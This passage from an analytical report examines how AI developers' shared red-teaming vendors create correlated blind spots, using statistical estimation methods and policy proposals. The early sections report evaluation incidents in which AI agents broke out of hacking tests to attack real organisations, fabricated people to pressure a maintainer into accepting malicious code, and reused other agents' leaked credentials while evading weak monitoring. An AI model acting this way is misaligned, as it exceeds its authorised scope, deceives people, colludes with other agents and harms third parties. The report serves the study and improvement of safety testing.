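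The failure accidentally exposed a blind spot at Anthropic, which had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its limits. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The figure was about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

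It is not publicly known whether the other three developers had the same gap in their tests. If they did, that would be a correlated blind spot, but hiring Irregular would be only one possible explanation. The developers could also have made the same assumptions about how a model behaves when it thinks it is in a simulation.

### A similar incident at a different evaluator

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own in late July, in tests that did not involve Irregular. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking exercises on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused,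 and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

This time AISI allowed internet access deliberately, because it wanted the models to have what a human attacker would have, including the ability to download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system designed to watch this test as it ran.

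Both evaluators tested models with the models' hacking filters off, and neither had live monitoring that could stop a model from leaving the exercise. Both also gave incomplete instructions. AISI named the networks the models could attack but did not explain how the models could use the internet. The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did not specify which systems were within bounds.

Clearer instructions might have helped. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 test with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often.

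AISI gave models internet access and disabled filters, which it calls "common practice" in testing leading models. A developer that had moved its testing from Irregular to AISI would have had less overlap with Irregular's other customers, but its models could still have attacked real systems. Practices common to several evaluators can matter as much for this kind of failure as developers' use of the same evaluator.

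Mythos 5 was another common factor. It took 17 of the 19 actions at AISI, in 9 of its 43 runs, and had also caused one of the most serious incidents at Irregular. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions at AISI, in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. So the same settings did not produce the same behaviour in every model.

But these counts are a poor basis for comparing the models, because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages inviting other agents to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. OpenAI says its model used an access token that another developer's agent had exposed. Testing several developers' models in one environment can therefore make their failures coincide even when the models have little in common.

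### How the warning spread

Sharing a supplier also helped the developers. Anthropic found its first three incidents by 24 July. OpenAI learned of its own from Irregular five days later, and Meta and Google also learned of theirs from Irregular. If each developer had used a different supplier with the same fault, one supplier's investigation would not have uncovered the break-ins at the others.

But the first warning came from OpenAI's public disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted Anthropic to begin its review. Anthropic then urged other developers to review their own tests. Irregular's private notices could reach only its customers, while a public report can also reach developers and evaluators that don't share a supplier.

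Customer confidentiality can also delay the warning. Irregular timed its public account to fit some customers' disclosures, and it wants rules agreed in advance for sharing evidence such as transcripts. In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance for developers and evaluators, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its reporting practices include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

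A single investigation can also miss things. Anthropic's first scan left out some transcripts because the company did not realise that those tests had internet access. Anthropic found the January incident only while collecting transcripts for METR, which has agreed to investigate all four incidents. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. AISI also plans to have METR review its own incident, so both reviews could have the same gaps.

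Irregular's immediate remedy also affected all its customers. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that by early August, Irregular had cut off internet access for every model it tests and did not plan to restore it until it had a new way to contain the models. That should prevent a repeat of the break-ins. But Irregular says some tests are less realistic without the internet, so until access returns, its customers may all miss dangerous abilities that a model shows only online.

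## How could anyone measure what all the red teams have missed?

Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If few of the second batch have marks, the lake must hold many more fish. This method is called capture-recapture, and it can also estimate how many flaws a model has. Suppose one team finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists. The estimated total is

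n₁n₂ / m

For example, suppose the first team finds 30 flaws, the second finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found two thirds of the first team's flaws. If it found the same share of all the flaws, its 40 are two thirds of the total, so the total is 60. The teams found 50 different flaws between them, so about 10 remain.

Both teams have to test the same version of the model. If the developer fixes the first team's flaws before the second team starts, the lists will have nothing in common and the formula will divide by zero.

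### Similar teams hide what they miss

The formula assumes that the flaws one team finds are no easier for the other team to find than the flaws the first team misses. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, and two similar teams each have a 0.9 probability of finding each of the same 50 flaws and a 0.1 probability of finding each of the other 50. The table compares them with two teams that have opposite strengths, where each usually finds the flaws the other usually misses.

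| Expected number of flaws | Similar teams | Opposite strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Found by each team | 50 | 50 |
| Found by both | 41 | 9 |
| Found by at least one | 59 | 91 |
| Estimated total | 61 | 278 |
| Estimated to remain | 2 | 187 |
| Actually remaining | 41 | 9 |

The estimate suggests that the similar teams have nearly finished, although they missed 41 flaws, and that the other pair has most of the work left, although it missed only 9. A developer that trusted these figures would stop testing in the case where more flaws remain.

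The covariance that makes two pools miss the same flaws also causes this error. If the teams find an average flaw with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the estimate is roughly the true total multiplied by p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + Cov). In the example, similar teams have a covariance of 0.16, so the estimate is about 0.25 / 0.41 = 0.61 of the true total.

A large overlap can therefore mean either that few flaws remain or that the teams are alike, and the two lists alone can't show which. The margin of error can't show this either. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all its logs. In one simulation, the logs lost records a fifth more often for actions that one of the sources could never record. The 95% confidence interval then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, yet it was barely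 wider than before.

### What happened in software inspections

Software engineers began using capture-recapture for inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Several inspectors read the same document separately and list its defects. The overlap between their lists helps the organisation decide whether to inspect the document again.

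Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, checked such estimates against eight documents whose defects they already knew. Each document had 15 to 29 defects and had been read by six to eight NASA software professionals. The estimates, calculated for many different groups of these readers, were generally too low. With fewer than four readers, no formula was both within 20% of the true number on average and free of extreme errors. One estimate based on three readers was fifteen times the true number.

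Briand and colleagues recommended a method called the jackknife for four or more readers, because it allows some defects to be harder to find than others. If k inspectors find D different defects, and f₁ of these were found by only one inspector, the simplest version estimates the total as

D + f₁(k − 1)/k

The jackknife is based on the idea that if many flaws were found only once, others were probably never found. Four similar teams from the example above would together find about 67 flaws, including 15 found by only one team. The jackknife would then estimate a total of 78. This is closer to the true total of 100 than the original estimate of 61, but it still implies that 11 flaws remain when the true number is 33.

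Thelin and Runeson later found, however, that the jackknife did worse than other methods in data from two inspection experiments, and that averaging several estimates was more reliable than any single formula.

Another correction sorts the defects into groups before estimating. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, proposed such a filter because the standard method's estimates were too low. According to Briand and colleagues, one version separated the defects that many inspectors had found from those that few had found. Its estimates were better but still too low, and a second version's were too high.

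Sorting would work in the example if someone knew which flaws were hard. The teams would each find 45 easy flaws, with 40.5 in common, and 5 hard ones, with 0.5 in common. The formula would give 50 for each group and the correct total of 100. Red teams can't sort flaws by difficulty in advance, but they could sort them by language or length of conversation. However, the hard group would often have too few findings. In the example, there is a 61% chance that the two teams have no hard flaw in common, in which case the formula can't give an estimate for that group.

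The statistician Douglas Chapman's correction, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, avoids dividing by zero. With five hard flaws on each list (n₁ = n₂ = 5), it estimates a total of 35 if the lists share none (m = 0) and 17 if they share one (m = 1). A single match cuts the estimate by about half, and both estimates are well below the true number, 50.

In *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) used a less demanding test. They simulated pairs of inspectors under 48 sets of conditions and checked whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting again. Chapman's formula did best, and was better than the usual practice of never inspecting again. So the overlap between two red teams might help a developer decide whether to pay for another round, even if it can't show how many flaws remain. But this would fail if the teams were very alike.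 The two similar teams in the example would appear to have found 97% of the flaws, so the developer would stop testing.

No correction can detect flaws that every available tester is certain to miss, because such flaws leave no trace in anybody's list.

### Planting flaws

A developer could estimate how many flaws its testers miss by planting some and counting how many of those they find. If testers find 16 of 20 planted flaws and 40 real ones, they have presumably found about 80% of the real ones too, so there are about 50 real flaws and the testers missed about 10. Briand and colleagues trace this idea in software engineering to Mills in 1972. It works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones, and Briand and colleagues cite an argument that planted flaws are usually much easier to find.

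In the example with 100 flaws, suppose a developer plants 20 flaws of the easy kind. A team would find 18 of them and 50 real flaws, and so estimate a total of about 56 real flaws. If half of the planted flaws were hard, the team would find 10 of the 20 and correctly estimate 100.

A developer could plant a flaw in an AI model by training a copy to comply with certain forbidden requests, but only in Thai or only after twenty turns. The developer would then learn how often each vendor misses that kind of flaw, which is the miss probability that the theory requires. Copying flaws from real incidents, as the railway researchers did, might make them more realistic. But someone has to think of a flaw before planting it, so this method can't reveal a blind spot that the developer shares with its testers. Training a flaw into the copy could also change its other behaviour and make it easy to recognise.

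### Waiting for failures after release

Failures that appear after release show some of what the testers missed. Suppose red teams find 59 flaws in a model before release, and users and attackers find another 12 in the following year. If all 12 were present during testing, the red teams missed at least 12 of 71, or 17%. The true share is probably higher, because people who misuse a model successfully have no reason to report it.

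To use this method, a developer needs its full list of earlier findings, reports of later failures sorted into the same classes, and a saved copy of the tested model to check that an update didn't introduce the flaw. To learn about shared vendors, someone would have to combine these records from several developers and see whether clients of the same vendor had missed the same classes. The comparison of red-team topics with conversations that users had flagged was a small step in this direction. It revealed the missing tests of image analysis and software, but it compared topics rather than flaws in a single model.

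### Estimating the chance of something new

A developer may care more about how soon users will meet a remaining flaw than about how many remain. In 1953, the mathematician I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate this. If 1,000 sessions include 30 kinds of failure that have each occurred only once, the chance that the next session will show a new kind is about 30 in 1,000, or 3%.

This estimate can mislead a developer that checks it repeatedly and stops testing as soon as it looks good. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks. They tried it on a dataset of about 5,000 sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had identified failures and the researchers had grouped them into 538 categories. Bringing the limit below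 10% took an average of 3,045 randomly drawn sessions. A version that relied mostly on a cheap, imperfect labeller needed reliable labels for only 896 sessions but had to examine 8,943 in total.

This method doesn't need two independent teams, but the test sessions must resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. Red-teamers deliberately write unusual prompts, and nobody knows how likely a real attacker is to write the same ones. The method therefore suits trial runs with ordinary users better than red teaming.

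It also assumes that the sessions are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that when tests may not be independent, a long series without a failure should sometimes make an assessor less confident in the software's reliability than a series with a few failures. One reason is that an unbroken run of passes may be a sign that the tests are too alike.

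### Sending every pool to every model

None of these methods can show whether a flaw was missed because of the vendor or the model. To find out, several vendors could each send a team to test each of several models. Organisers would then replay every successful attack on all the models. If vendor A's attack on one model also works on a second, and vendor B's team had tested the second without finding that flaw, B's team missed it. If the attack fails on the second model, the flaw may not have been there for B's team to find.

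A grid of five vendors and four models would need 20 teams, or 2,000 hours of testing at 100 hours per team. On top of that, organisers would have to replay each attack several times, because models don't always respond in the same way. An attack that works 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row.

The grid would also show how many flaws the models have in common. Bishop suggests estimating this for a pair of programs from the faults that testing finds in both. But the estimate would describe only the flaws that someone found, and the undiscovered ones could be more alike.

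### An experiment to test the main hypothesis

The grid becomes an experiment if the organisers control who tests what:

1. Each developer provides a fixed version of its model, and all teams get the same access.
2. Each vendor provides a list of qualified testers. The organisers draw the teams at random and randomly assign them to models, and nobody tests more than one model. If there isn't enough money for the whole grid, they also draw the vendor–model combinations at random.
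3. All teams are the same size and have the same brief, hours, tools and pay.
4. Judges who don't know which vendor produced a finding sort the findings into failure classes.
5. The organisers replay the attacks to see which models have each flaw.

Random selection stops a vendor from sending its best people to its most important client. Equal team sizes matter because larger teams find more flaws, so their findings overlap more even if they work the same way as smaller teams.

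The analysis compares pairs of teams from the same vendor with pairs from different vendors. In a same-vendor pair, two teams from vendor A each test a different model. In a mixed pair, a team from A tests one model and a team from vendor B tests the other. For each pair, the organisers take the flaws that exist in both models and count how many both teams missed. They should use only flaws that a third vendor's team found, because including A's own discoveries would make A look better than it is.

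If θA and θB are the two vendors' miss probabilities for a flaw, and these are the same for both models, the average difference between same-vendor and mixed pairs is

½E[(θA − θB)²]

This is zero if each flaw is equally hard for both vendors to find. In the example with opposite strengths, it is ½ × 0.8² = 0.32. Some of the difference may exist only because one vendor is better overall. If A misses every flaw with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, the formula gives 0.02, though neither has a special weakness. The organisers can remove this part by subtracting half the squared difference between the vendors' average miss rates.

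Here are three possible results if each team misses half of the flaws:

| Both miss, same vendor | Both miss, different vendors | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 9% | Vendors have different blind spots, so sharing one matters |
| 41% | 41% | All the vendors have the same blind spots |
| 25% | 25% | Teams miss flaws independently |

The second and third results would both count against the hypothesis that sharing a vendor makes developers miss the same flaws. But in the second case, the developers would still have correlated blind spots, and changing vendors wouldn't help. In the third, they would have little to worry about.

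A small experiment could easily miss a real difference. With 60 flaws on the list, the share that one pair of teams misses has a standard error of about six percentage points. The organisers would need many pairs, and they should decide beforehand how small a difference they would treat as no difference. They would also need several vendors, because they could learn little about the rest of the market by comparing only two.

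The closest existing study varied the reviewers' assigned perspective instead of the vendor. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, asked 30 students at Lund University to each look for defects in one of two requirements documents, one for a cash machine and the other for a parking garage. Ten read as users, ten as designers and ten as testers, and each group had its own instructions and method. The three groups found similar numbers of defects, and the researchers detected no significant difference in which defects each group found. In each document, the students found 24 defects in total, 10 of which were found by all three groups.

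Regnell and colleagues ran a simulation that suggested 30 people were enough to reveal fairly small differences, but only five students read each document from each point of view, and all the students came from the same university. The result suggests that giving similar people different instructions may not make them find different things, at least when all the defects are in one short document. A red-teaming experiment could test this by repeating the grid with a second brief, which would also guard against a narrow brief making very different vendors look alike.

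### Deciding whether two findings are the same

All of these comparisons depend on matching findings correctly. If the judges miss 8 of the 41 matches between the two similar teams, the estimated total rises from 61 to 76. If they miss 16, it rises to 100, which is the true total, but only because the missed matches happen to offset the effect of the teams' similarity. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where errors in genetic identification create "ghost" animals that nobody ever recaptures, which inflates the population estimate.

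Matching too freely also causes errors. When Theodoro matched log entries by the effects of the actions, entries for different actions with the same effect looked like matches. In one set of tests, the confidence interval contained the true number only 40.1% of the time, compared with 94.6% when every action had an exact identifier. Red-team findings have no such identifier. A judge who put every role-play attack in one class would find large overlaps between almost any two teams.

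Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes wouldn't prevent it, a practical rule that fits the purpose of failure classes well. To apply it, a developer could fix one team's finding in a copy of the model and see whether the other team's attack still worked. But the answer would depend on the fix. A filter that blocks one phrase would make nearly every finding look new, while retraining the model to refuse a whole subject might make unrelated findings look the same.

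Automated graders could do much of the sorting, but they may make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to detect some of these mistakes without knowing the right answers. They give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "these findings have the same cause" and "these findings have different causes". If both models accept both claims, they must have made a mistake in common. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the check could guarantee only that at least 11% were. The check can't detect an error when both graders consistently give the same wrong answer.

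### Secret findings and hidden testers

Outsiders can estimate overlap without seeing the working attacks, which developers have good reason not to publish. A trusted body could match the teams' findings privately and publish only how many flaws each team found and how many they had in common for each kind of risk. The British and American government institutes already hold the full set of attacks from one of Gray Swan's competitions, which sets a precedent for collecting attacks on several developers' models in one place. The body would need to be careful with small categories, because a report that no team found any biological flaws could help an attacker decide where to look.

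Contracts can also conceal who did the testing. If two vendors use the same subcontractor, some mixed pairs in the experiment are really same-vendor pairs. If this were true of 30% of the mixed pairs, a real difference of 0.32 would appear to be 0.22, and a smaller one might not be detected. The organisers could prevent this by asking vendors to give each tester a code that stays the same across companies. Vendors that keep their clients and workers confidential might refuse, and those that agreed might not be typical.

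### What system cards reveal

When developers release a model, they describe its testing in a system card. OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-6 Astra, including its system card, name some of the outside testers and give results on Gray Swan's benchmark. These disclosures let readers compare Astra with its predecessor, but they don't show which flaws Gray Swan found that OpenAI's own staff had missed.

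Reflection's report on its Beam model shows that several developers use attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, but not whether the same people attacked each model or missed the same things.

An overlap calculation requires figures like the hours reported for the Fable 5 bounty programme, but those hours cover only one source of testing. To fill in even one cell of the grid, an outsider would also need the team's brief and a list of the failure classes it found, including those the developer fixed before release.

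## What would make testing more diverse, and what would it cost?

Developers could vary their testing in at least seven ways. Nobody has run an experiment comparing suppliers directly, so the evidence for most of these methods comes from software engineering or from single exercises.

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence that it finds new kinds of failure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second, unlike vendor | Recruitment, training and methods | Good for software inspection, none for red-teaming vendors | Setting up and supervising another contract |
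| A separate brief | What the same people look for | Mixed | Planning time |
| Domain and language specialists | What testers know | Good for languages, thin for professions | High pay and few candidates |
| Open bounties and competitions | Who can take part | Many successful attacks, within limits that the organisers set | Prizes, and staff to sort the reports |
| Testing by rival developers | In-house assumptions | One exchange, which covered some unfamiliar subjects | Showing models to a competitor |
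| Government testers | Access and incentives | Little published | Public money and developers' staff time |
| Sharing findings | What each developer can check | Strong in theory, little measured | Leaks, and tests that become alike |

A separate brief is probably the cheapest option, but it can only redirect skills that testers already have. Testers who speak only English would still be unable to test in Thai. Changing the instructions also had little effect on what Regnell's students found.

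### Variety by chance and variety by design

A developer that hires two vendors separately leaves any difference between them to chance. It could instead require a difference, for example by having the second vendor test in other languages. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) compared these two approaches for pairs of programs and called them "unforced" and "forced" diversity.

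Part of the argument for forcing diversity holds even if the vendors have the same blind spots. Suppose one vendor does poor work on 10% of its projects and another does so on 40%, but the developer can't tell which is which. If two rounds of testing are inadequate only when both are poor, hiring each vendor for one round gives a 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% chance of inadequate testing. Choosing the vendor for each round by coin toss gives a 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% chance.

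Leaving the choice to chance is better only if the developer picks the better vendor often enough. The threshold is

1 / (1 + √k)

where k is the better vendor's rate of poor work divided by the worse vendor's. Here k is 0.25, so the developer would have to pick the better vendor more than two thirds of the time. The calculation also assumes that one vendor's two projects go wrong independently. If the same weakness spoils both, hiring that vendor twice is riskier than these figures suggest.

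Requiring programs to be written in different languages doesn't guarantee that their faults will differ. Popov and colleagues studied programs from an open contest, most written in C and the rest in Pascal. When they paired programs without regard to language, 2.3% of the pairs had at least one failure in common, compared with 1.6% when each pair had to contain one program in each language. But the Pascal programs were only half as likely to be faulty as the C programs. When both programs in a pair were faulty, the mixed-language pairs failed together more often than pairs chosen without regard to language (76% against 60%). The requirement reduced shared failures because it put a Pascal program in every pair, and it did not make the faults any more different.

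A second vendor can be worth hiring even if its blind spots overlap with the first's. In Knight and Leveson's data, pairs of programs from different universities failed together about 30 times as often as they would have if they failed independently. Even so, a single program failed 64 times as often as a pair failed together.

### When is a weaker vendor worth hiring?

Suppose a developer knows which of two vendors is better. Half of its model's flaws appear in English and half appear only in less common languages. The stronger vendor misses each English flaw with probability 0.1 and each of the others with probability 0.9. For the weaker vendor, those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.6. The developer can afford two rounds of testing, and a round costs the same from either vendor.

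| Rounds | Flaws missed |
|---|---|
| Strong vendor once | 50% |
| Weaker vendor once | 77.5% |
| Strong vendor twice | 41% |
| One round from each | 32% |
| Weaker vendor twice | 63% |

If the model starts with 100 flaws, the strong vendor's first round leaves 5 in English and 45 in other languages. A second round from the same vendor would find about 9 of these 50. The weaker vendor would find about 18, nearly all of them in other languages. A developer that ranked the two vendors by their total findings would drop the weaker one, even though it would be more useful for the second round.

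The general rule is to hire the weaker vendor for the second round if

E[θSθW] < E[θS²]

where θS and θW are the strong and weaker vendors' miss probabilities for a given flaw. In words, the weaker vendor must be better at finding what the strong one leaves behind. The choice reverses if the weaker vendor misses more than about 81% of the flaws in other languages. It also reverses if English flaws make up more than about 76% of the total, or of the total harm if the developer weights flaws by harm.

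In this example, the weaker vendor is worth hiring even if its round costs three times as much as one from the strong vendor. That one round would leave fewer flaws than three extra rounds from the strong vendor, which would leave 33%. Four extra rounds would leave 30%, so the weaker vendor stops being worth it at four times the strong vendor's price.

Other developers benefit too. If two developers each hire the strong vendor twice, the probability that both miss a flaw their models share is 0.33. If each developer instead hires both vendors once, the probability falls to 0.15, even though the developers still use the same vendors.

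In practice the developer would have to estimate the miss probabilities, perhaps by planting flaws. It could also buy a small trial from a new vendor and count only the failure classes that the developer's existing testers had not reported.

A new vendor also brings fixed costs. After the break-ins during outside tests in 2026, OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees with testers on scope, internet access, lowered safeguards, credential handling, monitoring and when to stop a test. A developer has to settle all of these terms with each new evaluator that does high-risk work. For a small project, that could cost more than the testing.

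### Specialists, crowds and early users

The evidence for using specialists is strongest for language and local knowledge, as in Singapore's exercises. But specialists are useful only if the project matches their knowledge, and CSET warns that the goals of a red-teaming exercise may not fit the testers' expertise. A virologist assigned mostly to test for fraud, for example, does a general tester's work at a higher price.

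Bounties and competitions are open to outsiders, but the organisers still decide which findings count. Anthropic's current bounty on HackerOne pays for cyber jailbreaks, so it gives nobody a financial reason to report a model that gives bad medical advice in Tamil. Developers are also unlikely to give the public a model without its safeguards, or to invite strangers to try to get help with biological weapons from one. A crowd of testers that several developers share, like Gray Swan's, does less to make each developer's testing different from the others'.

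CSET also suggests releasing a model to a small group of ordinary users before everyone gets it. Such a trial is more open-ended than red teaming and shows how people use the model in practice. It might have revealed that tests of image analysis and software were missing. It would reveal less about what a determined attacker could achieve, because few of the users would be trying to attack the model.

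### Rival developers and governments

A rival developer's staff have the skills to test a model, and their employer already pays them and has a strong incentive to find faults. The 2025 testing exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic produced no serious failure that OpenAI described as new, but it involved only two companies, so its results are weak evidence of what a Chinese developer or a company with a different kind of product would find.

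The main obstacle is secrecy. A developer can safely let a rival test models that are already public, but by then users have them too. Testing before release would be more useful but would reveal more about the developer's plans.

Government testers don't compete with developers or depend on them for revenue. They may also have classified knowledge about weapons that private vendors lack. But an institute that tests every major model is also a shared supplier, and if it uses the same exercises each time, it may leave the same gaps in every model's testing. It adds variety only when it does something that the developers' other testers don't.

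### Sharing findings without making tests alike

If one developer's testers find a flaw, every other developer can check for it with little effort. The danger is that developers will replace their own testing with each other's findings.

To see the difference, suppose developer 1 uses only pool A and developer 2 uses only pool B, the two pools with opposite strengths. Suppose also that every attack that works on one model works on the other if it has the same flaw.

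| What the developers do | Each developer's own miss rate | Flaw survives at both |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh rounds each, no sharing | 0.41 | 0.0081 |
| One fresh round each, then share findings | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Two fresh rounds each, then share findings | 0.0081 | 0.0081 |

Replacing the second round with the other developer's findings greatly lowers each developer's own miss rate, but it makes a shared flaw eleven times as likely to survive at both. Sharing findings in addition to running two fresh rounds avoids this drawback. A developer under pressure to cut costs would be tempted by the middle row, because its own miss rate falls while it pays for half as much testing.

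Developers can keep their testing varied by waiting until each round is over to exchange findings. If they exchange them before testers start, the testers may all begin from the same examples. Waiting also lets developers use the overlap between their lists of findings to estimate how many problems they have all missed.

AI developers can choose how much detail to share. Cybersecurity firms often publish general advice and keep the details for closed groups. A developer could similarly tell others that its model gave dangerous answers after a change of language, without passing on the prompts. The others would then have to write their own attacks, which might expose variants that the original prompts would not. But this takes more work, and a vague description might lead them to test the wrong thing.

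Sharing advice on how to run tests safely carries less risk of making attacks alike, because advice on sealing a test environment doesn't cover which flaws to look for. OpenAI planned in August to bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to improve safe testing practices, and Irregular was preparing a white paper on containment. A mistake in the advice could still affect every evaluator that followed it.

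### The case for shared suppliers

Very few people are able to test for some risks. Suppose one biosecurity evaluator misses 20% of serious flaws, while any general contractor misses 60%. If two developers hire separate general contractors whose misses are independent, a shared flaw goes undetected at both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If both hire the expert, that probability is at most 0.20, even if the expert misses the same flaws each time. Each developer's miss rate also falls from 60% to 20%.

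The advantage depends on how much better the expert is. If the contractors missed only 40% of flaws, the expert would still be the better choice for each developer, but a shared flaw could be slightly more likely to survive at both (20% against 16%). Both developers could also use the expert and each add a different contractor. If the contractors miss 60% of flaws, independently of the expert and each other, this would cut each developer's miss rate to 12% and the chance of a shared flaw surviving at both to 7%.

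A shared supplier can also pass lessons from one client to others, as Irregular did when it told other developers about the break-ins. An evaluator that has seen one model hide its actions can check the next model for the same behavior, if its contracts allow it.

Shared testing also makes results easier to compare. CSET wants outsiders to be able to judge whether one system was red-teamed better than another, which is hard if every developer uses different testers, briefs and scoring rules. If four different evaluators had run METR's pilot, readers could not have told whether differences in the results came from the companies or the evaluators. A common core of tests would allow comparison while leaving the rest of the budget for tests that differ.

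Security is also a reason to use few vendors, because each one that tests for biological or cyber risks holds dangerous prompts and answers and may have access to a model without its safeguards. But the Mercor breach shows that one theft from a shared vendor can expose several clients. Splitting the work among more vendors makes a theft more likely but reduces how much each theft reveals.

Using more vendors also makes it more expensive to check testers' backgrounds and to support people who spend their days reading descriptions of abuse. A large vendor with steady work can spread the cost of vetting, training and counselling over many clients. A developer that divides a small project among five new vendors has to inspect working conditions at all five. Large vendors can more easily afford these protections, though they don't necessarily treat workers better.

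These arguments are strongest for specialist evaluators, whose skills are scarce and whose work is dangerous to share widely. They are much weaker for general contractors who write ordinary jailbreaks in English, since many companies can do this work.

### What the rules require

Regulators mostly ask whether evaluators are independent of the developer. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most serious risks from general-purpose models. It defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. A single evaluator such as METR could meet that definition at every developer it works with.

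Signatories must test a model for these risks themselves and also have qualified outside evaluators test it. After release, they must give "an adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not punish evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. These terms make it easier for new evaluators to take part, which could make testing more diverse.

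Other parts of the code could make testing less diverse. The suggested qualifications for evaluation teams include a doctorate, a well-known evaluation method or three years' relevant work. These are sensible, but they favour people already in the field. The code also allows a developer to go ahead without an outside evaluation if it searches early, finds nobody qualified and allows for the extra uncertainty.

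A developer may also skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one that has already passed, scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks and has no known difference that would materially raise the risk. If the earlier model's testers missed a flaw, the later model could have the same flaw without any new outsider looking for it.

The code's advice on time is more helpful. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, far longer than Irregular has usually had. An evaluator with four weeks has more chance to write new tests for each client instead of reusing old ones. The code also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, which should help with harms that aren't on any list.

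The code's provisions on evaluators don't limit how many developers may use the same evaluator or ask developers to check for overlap. But signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with any available reports from outside evaluators, so the office could see when one evaluator had used the same method at several developers. Outsiders have less information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares outside testing at eight American and Chinese developers, which gives outsiders a starting point, but they would still need figures on hours and methods.

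American proposals also focus on independence from the developer. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent. Senator Adam Schiff, writing the same month in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), supported putting "truly independent monitors" inside every AI company.

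In December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary, set no deadline for finishing the audits, and allow all six companies to hire the same auditor. With less than a month between the announcement and the deadline, the companies may well choose from the few organisations that already know how to do this work.

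*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations. An earlier version of FRONTIER, introduced in July, already included independent audits, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

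The three bills would affect overlap differently. Under SAFE, one government body would test at every company, so its methods would affect all of them, though companies could still hire other testers. Under the other two, overlap would depend largely on how many organisations qualified as verifiers and how differently they worked. Hashim and colleagues mention no provision in any of the bills that deals with several developers using the same evaluator.

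A cap on the number of clients per evaluator would be a crude way to fill this gap. It could force a developer to replace the best biosecurity team with a much worse one, which, as the earlier example shows, can make shared flaws more likely to survive. Regulators could instead ask developers to report, in confidence, how many testing hours each supplier and subcontractor provided for each risk. If one supplier did nearly all the work at several developers, the regulator could ask each developer to add a round by testers with different skills. Reporting would take little work, since developers presumably know whom they pay, though they would have to get subcontractors' names from their vendors.
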